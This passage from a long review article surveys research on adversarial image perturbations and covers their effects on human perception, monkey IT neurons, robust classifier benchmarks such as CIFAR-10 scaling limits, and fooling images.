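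The learners did better on images without any perturbation, which matters for the debate about human vision because the enhancement must have drawn their attention to features that real moths and lesions have. In one moth species, it enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. In an animal photograph, it blurred or nearly erased buffalo standing behind an antelope. These edits change what the picture shows, which again suggests that such perturbations work by changing meaningful content rather than by exploiting a quirk of the visual system. They can also exaggerate, as when strongly enhanced images of harmless moles all tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, hiding how much real moles vary.

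### How far the result extends

No direct replication of the 2023 experiment appears to exist as of December 2026, although Gaziv and colleagues have released their images, networks and participants' answers. *L-WISE* supports the main finding, but Gaziv and DiCarlo co-wrote it. They also co-wrote *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), in which network-guided perturbations strongly changed the activity of chosen IT neurons in monkeys, though less than the network predicted.

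The 2023 experiment relied on a single network design, ResNet-50, and mostly on images of animals. Talbot and colleagues also enhanced images with vision transformers, which have a quite different design. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial training brings two other kinds of network closer to people in judging which images look alike. Neither result shows that these networks could make people see the wrong category. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with networks trained with L-infinity budgets, the usual kind in benchmarks, had a significantly weaker targeted effect on people than those made with networks trained with L2 budgets.

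Reznik and colleagues give a reason to doubt that adversarially trained networks categorize images as people do. They tested four such networks, all trained with L-infinity budgets. Using an image generator, they created 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%).

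The networks' agreement with people had to average 50%, because on every picture exactly one of the two networks matches a given person's choice. But one network could have done better than the others, and none did. A stronger test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in creating the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The study doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues, because its pictures were not small changes to photographs. A network can be a good guide to changes that affect people and still categorize many unfamiliar images differently than people do.

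Another limit is that Gaziv and colleagues pooled their participants' answers, with as few as two people per image, so a perturbation that works on one person might fail on another. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied such differences by generating about 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits and collecting answers from 246 people. A network adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person's choices about 5 percentage points more accurately than a network adjusted to the whole group. The researchers also used pairs of these personal networks to design digits that made two particular people disagree more often than images picked at random did. Perturbations tailored to one viewer might also work better than those Gaziv and colleagues used in 2023, but ambiguous digits are a much easier case than clear photographs of animals.

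The averages don't prove that every photograph has a nearby version that people would put in another category, let alone one for each of the other eight animals. Gaziv and colleagues read the 90% figure as a sign that such versions are common, and the 60% figure as a sign that some targets can't be reached within this perturbation budget. The second inference is less secure, because a model other than ResNet-50 might have found perturbations that worked for the failed images.

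## Is the visual cortex as easily disturbed as an artificial network?

Individual recording sites in a monkey's visual cortex are roughly as easy to disturb as the units of an adversarially trained network, and apparently much harder to disturb than those of a standard one. In the experiments that support this, researchers record how neurons respond to thousands of images, fit a network to the recordings, and run a gradient search on that network for perturbations. This network should be a better surrogate for the brain than one trained only to label photographs. But there is little evidence linking disturbed neurons to changes in the category a viewer reports.

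An electrode in IT picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. Many recordings combine the spikes of several neurons around one electrode, so researchers refer to sites rather than individual neurons. A site's response is its spike rate in a short window after the image appears.

### Turning a human face into a monkey face

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, showed the same altered images to monkeys and people. They recorded from electrodes in the face patches of two macaques, small areas of IT whose neurons respond much more to faces than to other objects. They tried to turn human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and noise patterns into human faces.

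The researchers measured the strength of a change by its mean squared error, which is the square of the RMS change. They tested ten values from 200 to 800, or 14 to 28 grey levels RMS. The nearest of 250 monkey faces was typically 2,800 away from a human face, so they considered 800 safely short of replacing one face with the other. The margin is smaller in RMS terms, because the nearest face was 53 grey levels away and the largest change tested was 28, slightly more than half that distance. By the replacement argument, any system that recognises both faces must change its answer for at least one of them when the change reaches about half the distance between them.

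Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of using the budget:

- Plain blending mixes the image with the nearest face of the target kind.
- Aligned blending first shifts, rotates or rescales the target face for a better match.
- Translation blends the image with a version of itself produced by CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of picture into another.
- The network attack runs a gradient search on 14 standard networks.
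- The neuron-model attack runs a gradient search on a model of 22 face neurons from one of the monkeys. In its most successful form, it tries to reproduce the average response of all 22 to the target category.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on neural responses to unaltered images, then used it to infer which category the responses to altered images indicated. The classifier was about 98% accurate on unaltered human and monkey faces. People recruited online chose between two categories for each of the same images, with at least a second to look and no mask. The table shows how often the best method succeeded at the largest image change allowed. The controls were untargeted distortions, such as blur, and targeted changes turned upside down.

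| Attempted change | Monkey neurons | People | Best control in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (translation) | 64% (neuron model) | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (aligned blending) | 77% (aligned blending) | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% (aligned blending) | 94% (plain blending) | 18% |

The human results are more convincing than the neural ones. In people, the best targeted change beat every control by a wide margin. In the neurons, untargeted damage alone often made the classifier label a monkey face as human, so the 69% success rate is weak evidence that targeting mattered. The 21% for translation changes is also doubtful, because the same changes turned upside down succeeded 16% of the time, which was not reliably lower. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the flipped changes still contained features of a monkey face.

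Noise was the easiest starting point because a faint face laid over noise still looks like a face, and noise has no category of its own to compete with it. Being asked whether each image was a face may also have encouraged people to see faces. Even the network attack got about 15% "face" answers at the smallest budget.

Otherwise the network attack barely worked on either people or neurons. When the attack was used to turn noise into faces, the neural classifier detected a face 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for unaltered noise. If feedback within the brain protects people from such attacks, as Elsayed and colleagues suggested, the first spikes might indicate the wrong category before later ones correct it. Yuan and colleagues divided the neural response into 10-millisecond windows and found no consistent sign of this.

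The researchers also estimated the strength at which the best method would succeed half of the time. For standard networks, they used the network attack. In RMS grey levels, the results were:

| Attempted change | People | Monkey neurons | Standard networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 27 | 32 | 1.4 |
| Monkey face to human face | 23 | no reliable estimate | 2.1 |
| Noise to human face | 8 | 22 | 73 |

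(The 32 and the 8 are extrapolations beyond the tested range.) Yuan and colleagues say the thresholds for altering faces are over 100 times lower in networks than in primates. That ratio again refers to squared errors. On the RMS scale used here, people tolerated 11 to 19 times as much change as the networks. The true ratio is probably smaller, as the researchers acknowledge, because optimising an image against a network is much easier than against a primate.

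The 73 in the last row shows how badly a gradient search can do even with full access. Replacing the noise with the nearest human face would have taken only 43 grey levels and would always have worked. The test was also stricter for networks, which had to rank "human face" above a thousand other categories.

### Six days of attacks on the same neurons

Yuan and colleagues' neuron model had two weaknesses. They built it on a standard network, and they fitted it only once, to responses to unaltered images. Their own tests showed that models fitted this way predict responses to altered images poorly.

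Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, avoided both problems. They wanted to know how far the worst small perturbation can move the response of a single IT site. Because a site responds in spikes per second and a network unit in arbitrary numbers, they divided each change by the normal variation of that site or unit. This gives the normalised sensitivity:

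s(ε) = average over images x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | r(x + δ) − r(x) | ] / σ,

where r is the response, δ the perturbation, ε the L2 budget, and σ the standard deviation of the response across many unaltered photographs. A value of 1 means that the worst perturbation typically moves the response by one standard deviation.

For a network unit, PGD can estimate the maximum directly. For the 21 IT sites, Guo and colleagues used a loop that ran for six days:

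1. They ran PGD on their current model to find the perturbation that should change each site's response most, upwards or downwards. On the first day they used 1,000 photographs.
2. They showed a monkey the original and perturbed photographs in random order, each for 100 milliseconds, and counted spikes.
3. They refitted the model to the responses to both kinds of image.
4. The next day they started again with new photographs.

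The model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an added layer that used its features to predict responses at the 21 sites. This layer began with random weights, so the first day's perturbations were not yet aimed at the real sites. By the last day, the model had been trained on about 100,000 responses, many of them to earlier attacks generated with it that had failed or only partly worked.

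The researchers tested L2 budgets from 1 to 10, or 0.7 to 6.6 grey levels RMS. Perturbations of this size shifted the responses of units in a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, and two networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The attacks changed the response of every recorded site, and the change grew with the budget. Gaussian noise of the same size and blending towards a photograph of another category had much smaller effects, which helps explain why earlier experiments missed this sensitivity.

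Small perturbations could even override a site's category preference. Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by what they respond to most, such as faces or hands. Guo and colleagues took images from the category that drew the weakest response from a site, for instance dogs, and perturbed them to raise that response. At one example site, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.5 was enough to match the usual response to the site's preferred category. The average norm needed across 17 sites was 4.0, an RMS change of 2.6 grey levels. At a norm of 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

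The perturbed images usually didn't look like the site's favourite category. So a site that fires strongly for one kind of object isn't necessarily detecting that object, and a very small change to any ordinary photograph can reverse the preference the site shows among such photographs.

### Why the measured sensitivity is a lower bound

Researchers can measure only the perturbations they try, so the worst one may change a neural site's response more than any they found. Nobody can compute the gradient of a monkey's neurons, or a person's, so every attack on a brain relies on an imperfect model of it.

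The effect measured in the six-day loop depended heavily on the model. At the smallest perturbation budget, an L2 norm of 1, the effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, presumably because the model had become better at finding what disturbed the monkey's neurons, not because the neurons had become more fragile. Even by the sixth day, the model may not have found the worst perturbations.

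Guo and colleagues also analysed the spikes cautiously. The same image produces a different number of spikes each time, so averaging the size of every difference would count this random variation as an effect. Instead, they used the previous day's model to predict whether each response would rise or fall, and subtracted any change that went against the prediction. This lowers the estimate whenever the model predicts the wrong direction.

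Better attacks on the IT sites could only widen the gap between them and adversarially trained units, because the sites already appear more sensitive. But better attacks could shrink the sites' tenfold advantage over the standard network. Another 2.7-fold improvement, for example, would leave the sites just under four times less sensitive than that network. So the experiment is much stronger evidence that adversarially trained units are at least as stable as these sites than it is evidence that cortex is far more stable than a standard network.

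The comparison also covers only 21 sites in one monkey and one layer in each network. The result for adversarially trained networks depends on their training budget, and a network trained at a smaller budget would probably have been more sensitive, perhaps more sensitive than the IT sites.

### Steering several sites at once

A viewer's report presumably depends on the joint activity of many neurons, so a more relevant test is whether an image can push a whole group into a chosen pattern of activity. In their 2025 monkey experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tried this with groups of recording sites, usually about ten at a time. On the first day they recorded the sites' responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to design perturbations for new photographs, which they tested the next day.

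The goal might be to raise activity at one site without changing the others, or to raise it at several sites in set proportions. The researchers treated the group's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per site, rescaled so that natural variation was equal and uncorrelated in every direction. When a perturbation moves this point, movement along the chosen direction is the intended effect, and movement in any other direction is a side effect.

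In the simplest test, the researchers tried to raise activity at one of seven sites at a time. Activity at three target sites rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations on average, while the other sites changed little. The first target site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the same photographs, but averaged 514 with the perturbation.

For mixed patterns across ten sites, the intended effect was typically 2.7 standard deviations, compared with about 4 for a site's natural range from its weakest to its strongest response. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the side effect on individual images. It was 4.9 times as large when the researchers averaged the movement over many images, because the side effects point in different directions for different photographs and partly cancel.

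These ratios compare the intended effect with the typical side effect in a single other direction. With ten sites there are nine other directions, and the side effects in all of them add up to a movement of about 3 standard deviations. The steering was strong and far better aimed than a random push, but on a single image the group still moved about as far in unwanted directions as in the chosen one.

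The model consistently predicted better control than the researchers achieved. To find out why, they used one network in place of a monkey and fitted their model to its units. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Much of the shortfall could therefore come from the difficulty of fitting such a model, even when its basic design is right. This is another reason to expect real neurons to be more controllable than the researchers measured.

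Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible. They limited the predicted side effects but gave no pixel budget, so the results cannot be placed on the common scale. They also did not test what the monkeys saw.

### Good predictions do not guarantee control

Both of the more successful attacks used adversarially trained networks, and later experiments indicate that this training matters. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The two predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter photographs so that a site's predicted response would rise step by step, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. Images from the adversarially trained network changed the real responses precisely as intended,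 and it controlled the neurons far better than the standard network did.

A related talk abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), reports correlations above 0.8 between intended and measured responses for some sites. It describes the successful images as more shape-like and the others as more texture-like. According to Reznik and colleagues, the full 2026 study by Prince, Wang and colleagues also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) concludes from that work that accurate prediction does not ensure control.

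A possible reason is the way researchers fit a network to a brain. They give each of the network's many features a weight, and Prince (2025) argues that this method is flexible enough to predict well from features that the brain does not use. On ordinary photographs, such features can vary together with the ones that matter to the neurons. An attack separates the two because it changes whatever the model is most sensitive to.

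*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) fitted 14 networks, along with adversarially trained ones, to existing brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. The networks predicted activity in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes about equally well. But perturbations with an L2 norm of 5 (about 3 grey levels RMS) drastically changed the predictions of most standard models, while shuffled versions of the same perturbations had almost no effect. Adversarially trained models were much more stable.

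A perturbation that disrupted one standard model usually had little effect on another, so there is no reason to expect it to affect a real brain. The failure of the network attack in Yuan and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence of the monkeys' robustness. Perturbations from adversarially trained models transferred better, especially when McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger perturbations. They also made sense to a viewer, as those aimed at the face area made images look more or less like faces.

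McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the fragility of standard models as a clear difference from the brain. The models probably are more fragile, but McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that the brain hardly responds to changes too small to see. Recordings by Guo and colleagues show that single sites in monkey IT do respond to perturbations of this size. A brain scan averages over many neurons, and McNeal and Ratan Murty did not measure how its signal responds to a targeted perturbation.

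### Do networks gain robustness by imitating the cortex?

Networks that learn to imitate the visual cortex become more robust, even if IT is no more stable than an adversarially trained network. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to classify photographs while also matching human brain activity in one of seven visual areas. The later the area in the visual pathway, the better the network withstood PGD. Matching random signals, or brain responses to the wrong images, did not give the same benefit.

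The two findings are compatible. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than standard units, so training a standard network to imitate them could make it less sensitive too. The imitation study gives no evidence that this helps more than adversarial training does.

Shao and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from a change in the kind of detail the networks relied on. The imitating networks relied more on coarse patterns in an image, and on a band of medium-sized detail that people need for recognising objects. Across the networks, reliance on this band correlated with robustness at 0.98. But training new networks to favour the band directly reduced their robustness. Training them to favour coarse patterns helped only modestly, although it shifted their reliance much further than imitation had. The change in preferred detail therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of learning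 brain-like features, and the source of the added robustness remains unknown.

### From disturbed neurons to changed reports

Neurons can change their responses without viewers noticing any change in what they see. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two images shown in quick succession were identical. When the images differed by one of the team's perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same perturbations had measurably changed the responses of IT sites. The comparison crosses species, because the perturbations targeted one monkey's neurons and the viewers were human, but it still suggests that IT sites can respond to differences that viewers don't report. Gaziv and colleagues similarly suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept.

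An older brain-imaging study seems to show a more stable cortex. In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three people while they viewed 40 photographs, slightly perturbed versions that AlexNet confidently misclassified, and noise-like images that AlexNet confidently assigned to the original categories. For each set, the researchers measured how much the brain's response differed between every pair of images. In all five visual areas they examined, the pattern of differences for the originals was much more similar to the pattern for the perturbed photographs than to the pattern for the noise-like images, which matches what people see.

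However, this measure is too coarse to show that the cortex is robust, because a system can look stable on it and still be fooled. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, the perturbed photographs resembled the originals at least as closely as the noise-like images did in every layer before the last, yet AlexNet misclassified them. The perturbations also came from AlexNet, a standard network that is probably a poor surrogate for a person.

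Simple pooling could explain how a stable report arises from unstable sites. Suppose that a later stage of the brain averages the evidence from N sites, each of which distinguishes dogs from birds equally well. A small perturbation of L2 norm ε, aimed at one site, can shift that site's response by gε, where g is the length of its gradient. If the sites are sensitive to unrelated changes in the image, their gradients are at right angles, and the best perturbation of the same size shifts the average by only

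gε / √N.

The attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large to move the average of 100 such sites as to move a single site by the same amount. If all the sites are sensitive to the same change, averaging them gives no protection. Real sites seem at least partly independent, since Gaziv and colleagues could raise the response of one site and leave its neighbours almost unchanged.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, perturbations with an average L2 norm of 4 reversed a single site's preference, while the perturbations that changed most people's reports in 2023 had a norm of 30. The two figures measure different things, but averaging just 56 fully independent sites would produce a gap of that size, and IT contains roughly 10 million neurons. Averaging could therefore explain the contrast between sensitive neurons and stable reports, which Guo and colleagues call an apparent paradox, without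 a special error-correcting mechanism, though the brain may have one. They also consider that human and monkey recognition may seem more robust than it is because nobody had attacked it with a comparable search.

Pooling makes an attack harder but not impossible, because an attacker can target the whole population of neurons. Yuan and colleagues did this by using their neuron model to target the average response to monkey faces. Disturbed neurons don't always lead to changed reports, yet at the largest perturbation budget, the images changed 64% of people's reports and only 19% of the categories read from the monkeys' neurons. The classifier may have missed neural changes that mattered to the viewers, because it was trained on unaltered images and used recordings from only a small sample of neurons in another species.

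Activity in these areas influences what an animal reports. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex changed the perceptual choices of two macaques. But an electric current can produce activity that no small change to a photograph would produce. None of the experiments with perturbed images recorded a monkey's neurons while the same monkey reported what it saw.

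## How many of the images that defeat a robust classifier also defeat people?

People could no longer recognise the original category in 28% of the images that defeated a robust classifier, according to the most thorough count so far, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The study used the small images of CIFAR-10 and the benchmark budget of 8/255, which limits the change in each pixel value to 8 grey levels. This is well below the 20 levels at which people usually abandoned the original category in the 2023 experiment with animal photographs. The assumption that this budget never changes the correct category is evidently wrong for some images.

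### A plateau below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues first asked whether larger networks and more data would make classifiers fully robust. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, made by image generators in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data:

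L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, the researchers put E at 0.48. In their training runs, accuracy under attack followed the loss almost in a straight line:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

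A loss of 0.48 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, which is their plateau near 90%. If the synthetic images are only as realistic as the best they had, E is about 0.56 and the plateau drops to 84%.

The plateau is a very long extrapolation from the data. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. They estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. They also fitted a more complex formula, in which E is 0.52, and the same conversion then gives a plateau of 87%. The exact height of the plateau is uncertain, but it is clearly below 100% under both formulas.

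A plateau could mean that the training method has a weakness or that some perturbed images no longer show their original category. To find out which, the researchers examined the images.

### Showing the network's failures to people

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the best network failed on 2,629 of them under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the perturbed versions of all 2,629, choosing from the ten categories and marking their confidence as low or high. They worked at their own pace over several days, and also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a vision-language model from OpenAI, also labelled the perturbed images.

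Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original category, or if one gave it with high confidence. A single unsure answer was not enough, because it could be a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. The 727 are label-changing images, meaning perturbed images in which people no longer see the original category.

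For 39% of the label-changing images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The researchers call these images deceptive, because they seem to show a different object. In the published examples, the attack gave a cat the features of a bird and gave a horse the features of a dog. The other label-changing images are ambiguous and show no clear object.

| Result under attack | Images | Share of the test set |
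|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, original category still recognisable | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

The count of 727 depends on the rule. If an image looks half like a horse and half like a dog, and all four raters guess between the two, at least two of them will pick the original category 69% of the time, so most such images pass as valid. Adding more raters under the same rule could only lower the count. On the other hand, the rule doesn't account for whether the raters recognised the unaltered image, so some of the 727 may have been unclear from the start. The deceptive images are stronger evidence, because at least two people and the network had to give the same wrong category.

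These results fit the earlier finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to change features that people can see. An attack on a standard network with the same perturbation budget would defeat the network nearly every time, but would probably produce far fewer label-changing images.

### From the counts to 90%

On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 perturbed images correctly, or 64%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right on every image the network got right:

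(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the images correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is more robust than the network, because the attack was not aimed at GPT-4.

The researchers then removed the label-changing images from the benchmark. The network's score becomes

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%,

and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The network's score was bound to rise, because every removed image was one of its failures.

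The new score is probably too high. AutoAttack can use the whole budget, but a smaller change to the same photograph might already have fooled the network while people still saw the original category. In the 2023 experiment, fooling people took about twice the perturbation strength needed to fool a robust network. The network's score should stay at the original 73.71% if such smaller changes exist for all 727 images, and rise to 80.98% if they exist for none and all 727 are counted as correct.

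### How far off is the human estimate?

The 90.46% figure most likely overestimates how well people would do if the attack targeted them. AutoAttack searched for perturbations that would defeat the network, and the raters saw only the results. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure doesn't show how people would perform as the target. A search aimed at a particular viewer would presumably find more images which that viewer gets wrong, though nobody knows how many.

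Assuming that people would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly also raises the estimate, since nobody checked those images and people make mistakes. If people got 2% of them wrong, the estimate would fall by 1.5 percentage points, to about 89%.

The choice of raters probably raises it further. They knew the ten categories well, knew that the images had been attacked, had unlimited time and could see their running scores. Fatigue may have lowered it, since each person labelled 5,258 images. With only three raters, chance could shift the average in either direction, but all three were at least 21% less accurate on the perturbed images than on unaltered ones.

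The figure probably overstates the harm done by the attack. The network misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered test images, so 632 of its 2,629 failures were images it got wrong before any perturbation. People also got some of the originals wrong. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the originals, which implies 85% to 89% accuracy on the originals, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. So 300 to 400 of the average rater's 954 errors would probably have happened without the attack. The attack itself lowered people's accuracy on the full test set by only about 6 percentage points.

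CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. A horse's head may cover just a few dozen pixels, and changing them slightly can remove much of what identifies the animal as a horse. The estimate is therefore probably too low for ordinary photographs at the same budget. People made relatively few errors on Veerabadran and colleagues' larger photographs even with perturbations of 16 grey levels, although those perturbations came from standard networks.

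The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues plateaus at about 90%, and they see its match with the human estimate of 90.46% as support for the law. The match looks partly accidental, because only the networks faced an attack designed against them. The human figure also includes mistakes people would have made without any attack. Still, label-changing images could partly explain the plateau. The researchers also found that the weaker attacks used in training can produce such images, including a horse that people might take for a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network that "horse" is the only correct answer.

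### Where the benchmarks stand

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow since 2024. As of April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. On the same test, the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 44.04%, and the best entry from 2023 scores 71.07%.

Two reported figures are higher. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to the 73.71% network, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that step lowered this to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% for a vision transformer that does not appear in the ranking. The model is a fairly ordinary transformer adversarially trained on synthetic images, so there is no special reason to suspect the result, but the paper tested it only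 with AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on ImageNet, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, though an adapted attack might lower that score too. The newest network in the RobustBench rankings dates from 2024. The table also includes CIFAR-100, which has equally small images in 100 categories. The best RobustBench score on it is 42.66%.

| Benchmark and budget | Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
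|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (ranked first) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (unranked) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (ranked first) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (unranked) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

No comparable count of label-changing images appears to exist for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The closest is an informal test in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Fort attacked a classifier that combines the outputs of many layers of a network, within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A lecture audience saw two of the resulting CIFAR-100 images and chose from a short list of categories. Like the classifier, they labelled a perturbed image of a house as a road and one of the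 sea as a mountain. Fort argues that such cases should not count as failures.

Two hand-picked images show that label changes can happen on CIFAR-100, but not how often. They are also weak evidence of how robust the classifier is. Fort's preliminary figure for its accuracy under attack is just over 20%, while *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports 14% on CIFAR-100 for this type of defence. Most of the attacks therefore succeed, but nobody has counted how many also change what people see.

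For ImageNet, the smaller budget and larger images should make it harder to turn a dog into a bird. But a much smaller change might be enough to turn one dog breed into another. Checking this would require raters who can tell the breeds apart.

### What would a score of 90% or 100% mean?

A robust accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 would now be a sign that something is wrong, because the network would have to answer "horse" for a picture in which most people see a dog. Robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the budget, so the 727 label-changing images test any network, not just the one they were designed to fool. A network that agreed with people on the 284 or so deceptive images could score at most 97.2%. If it also declined to give the original category for the ambiguous ones, it could score at most 92.7%.

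A score of 90% is harder to interpret. It would equal the human estimate, but the network would have reached it under an attack aimed at the network, which the people never faced. The network could therefore be more robust than people at this budget. It could also have reached 90% by keeping the original category on deceptive images while still failing on hundreds that people recognise easily. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show people the images the network still gets wrong, along with perturbed images on which its answer didn't change.

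The benchmark is still informative at today's scores, because people could recognise the original category in 72% of the best network's failures. If that network got all of those images right under attack, its score would rise from 73.7% to 92.7%.

Even genuine progress of this kind might not make networks categorise other images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation, across 17 robust ImageNet networks, between accuracy under attack and agreement with people on the generated pictures.

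## Where do machines see a category that people do not?

Networks confidently assign categories to images that look like noise to people, and some keep their answer after an image has been changed to show something else. Robust accuracy measures only whether an answer stays the same when an ordinary photograph is changed slightly, so it doesn't detect either problem. A network can do well on that test by ignoring changes that matter to people, and it can do well even if its category boundaries are not where people would put them.

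To judge such cases, researchers need a reference labeller, often called the oracle, whose answer counts as correct. The oracle is usually a group of people, though in artificial problems it can be a rule. A classifier shows excess sensitivity if its answer changes when the oracle's does not, which is the error ordinary adversarial attacks are designed to find. It shows excess invariance if its answer stays the same when the oracle's changes.

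Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe a classifier that sometimes changes its answer when the correct label stays the same, and sometimes keeps its answer when the correct label changes. It must decide whether a point in 500-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. The correct label comes from measuring the point's distance from the centre. The classifier measures this distance too but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, which hardly matters for random points. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly switches to "inner". The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and lengthen it in the ignored coordinates alone until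 it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still answers "inner". Sliding works only on the outer sphere and lengthening only on the inner one, so a researcher who tried only one attack would miss some of the errors.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

The fooling images that Zhou and Firestone asked people to decipher came from an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which generated them with an evolutionary algorithm. The program stores the best image found so far for each category, picks one of them at random, changes it slightly and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher in any category than the image stored for that category, it replaces the stored image.

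In one version, the program changed individual pixel values, which produced images like television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical and repeating patterns. A classifier for handwritten digits was at least 99.99% confident about static-like images after fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet, which has 1,000 ImageNet categories, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 22% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 categories reached 99%. For the patterned images, its median confidence was 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence on real photographs.

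Many of the patterns contain a feature of the object they are classified as. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier only needs features that distinguish one category from the others. The classifier also divides the whole space of possible images into categories, including vast regions far from any photograph. An image deep inside the "baseball" region is classified with high confidence even if it looks nothing like the baseballs used in training.

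The researchers tried to fix this by adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra category. For the digit classifier, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because evolution still produced new fooling images. It worked better on ImageNet, where the median confidence of new fooling images fell to 12%. But the retrained network had partly learned to detect images from the pattern generator. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of generator in the extra category.

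Fooling images show that a network's confidence is no guide to whether an image contains an object. They are weaker evidence of whether networks and people distinguish between objects in the same way. Before retraining, AlexNet could not answer "none of these", so a confidence of 99% meant only that "baseball" fitted far better than the other 999 categories. People who had to choose a label also chose the same one as the network more often than chance.

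### Digits that change for people but not for the network

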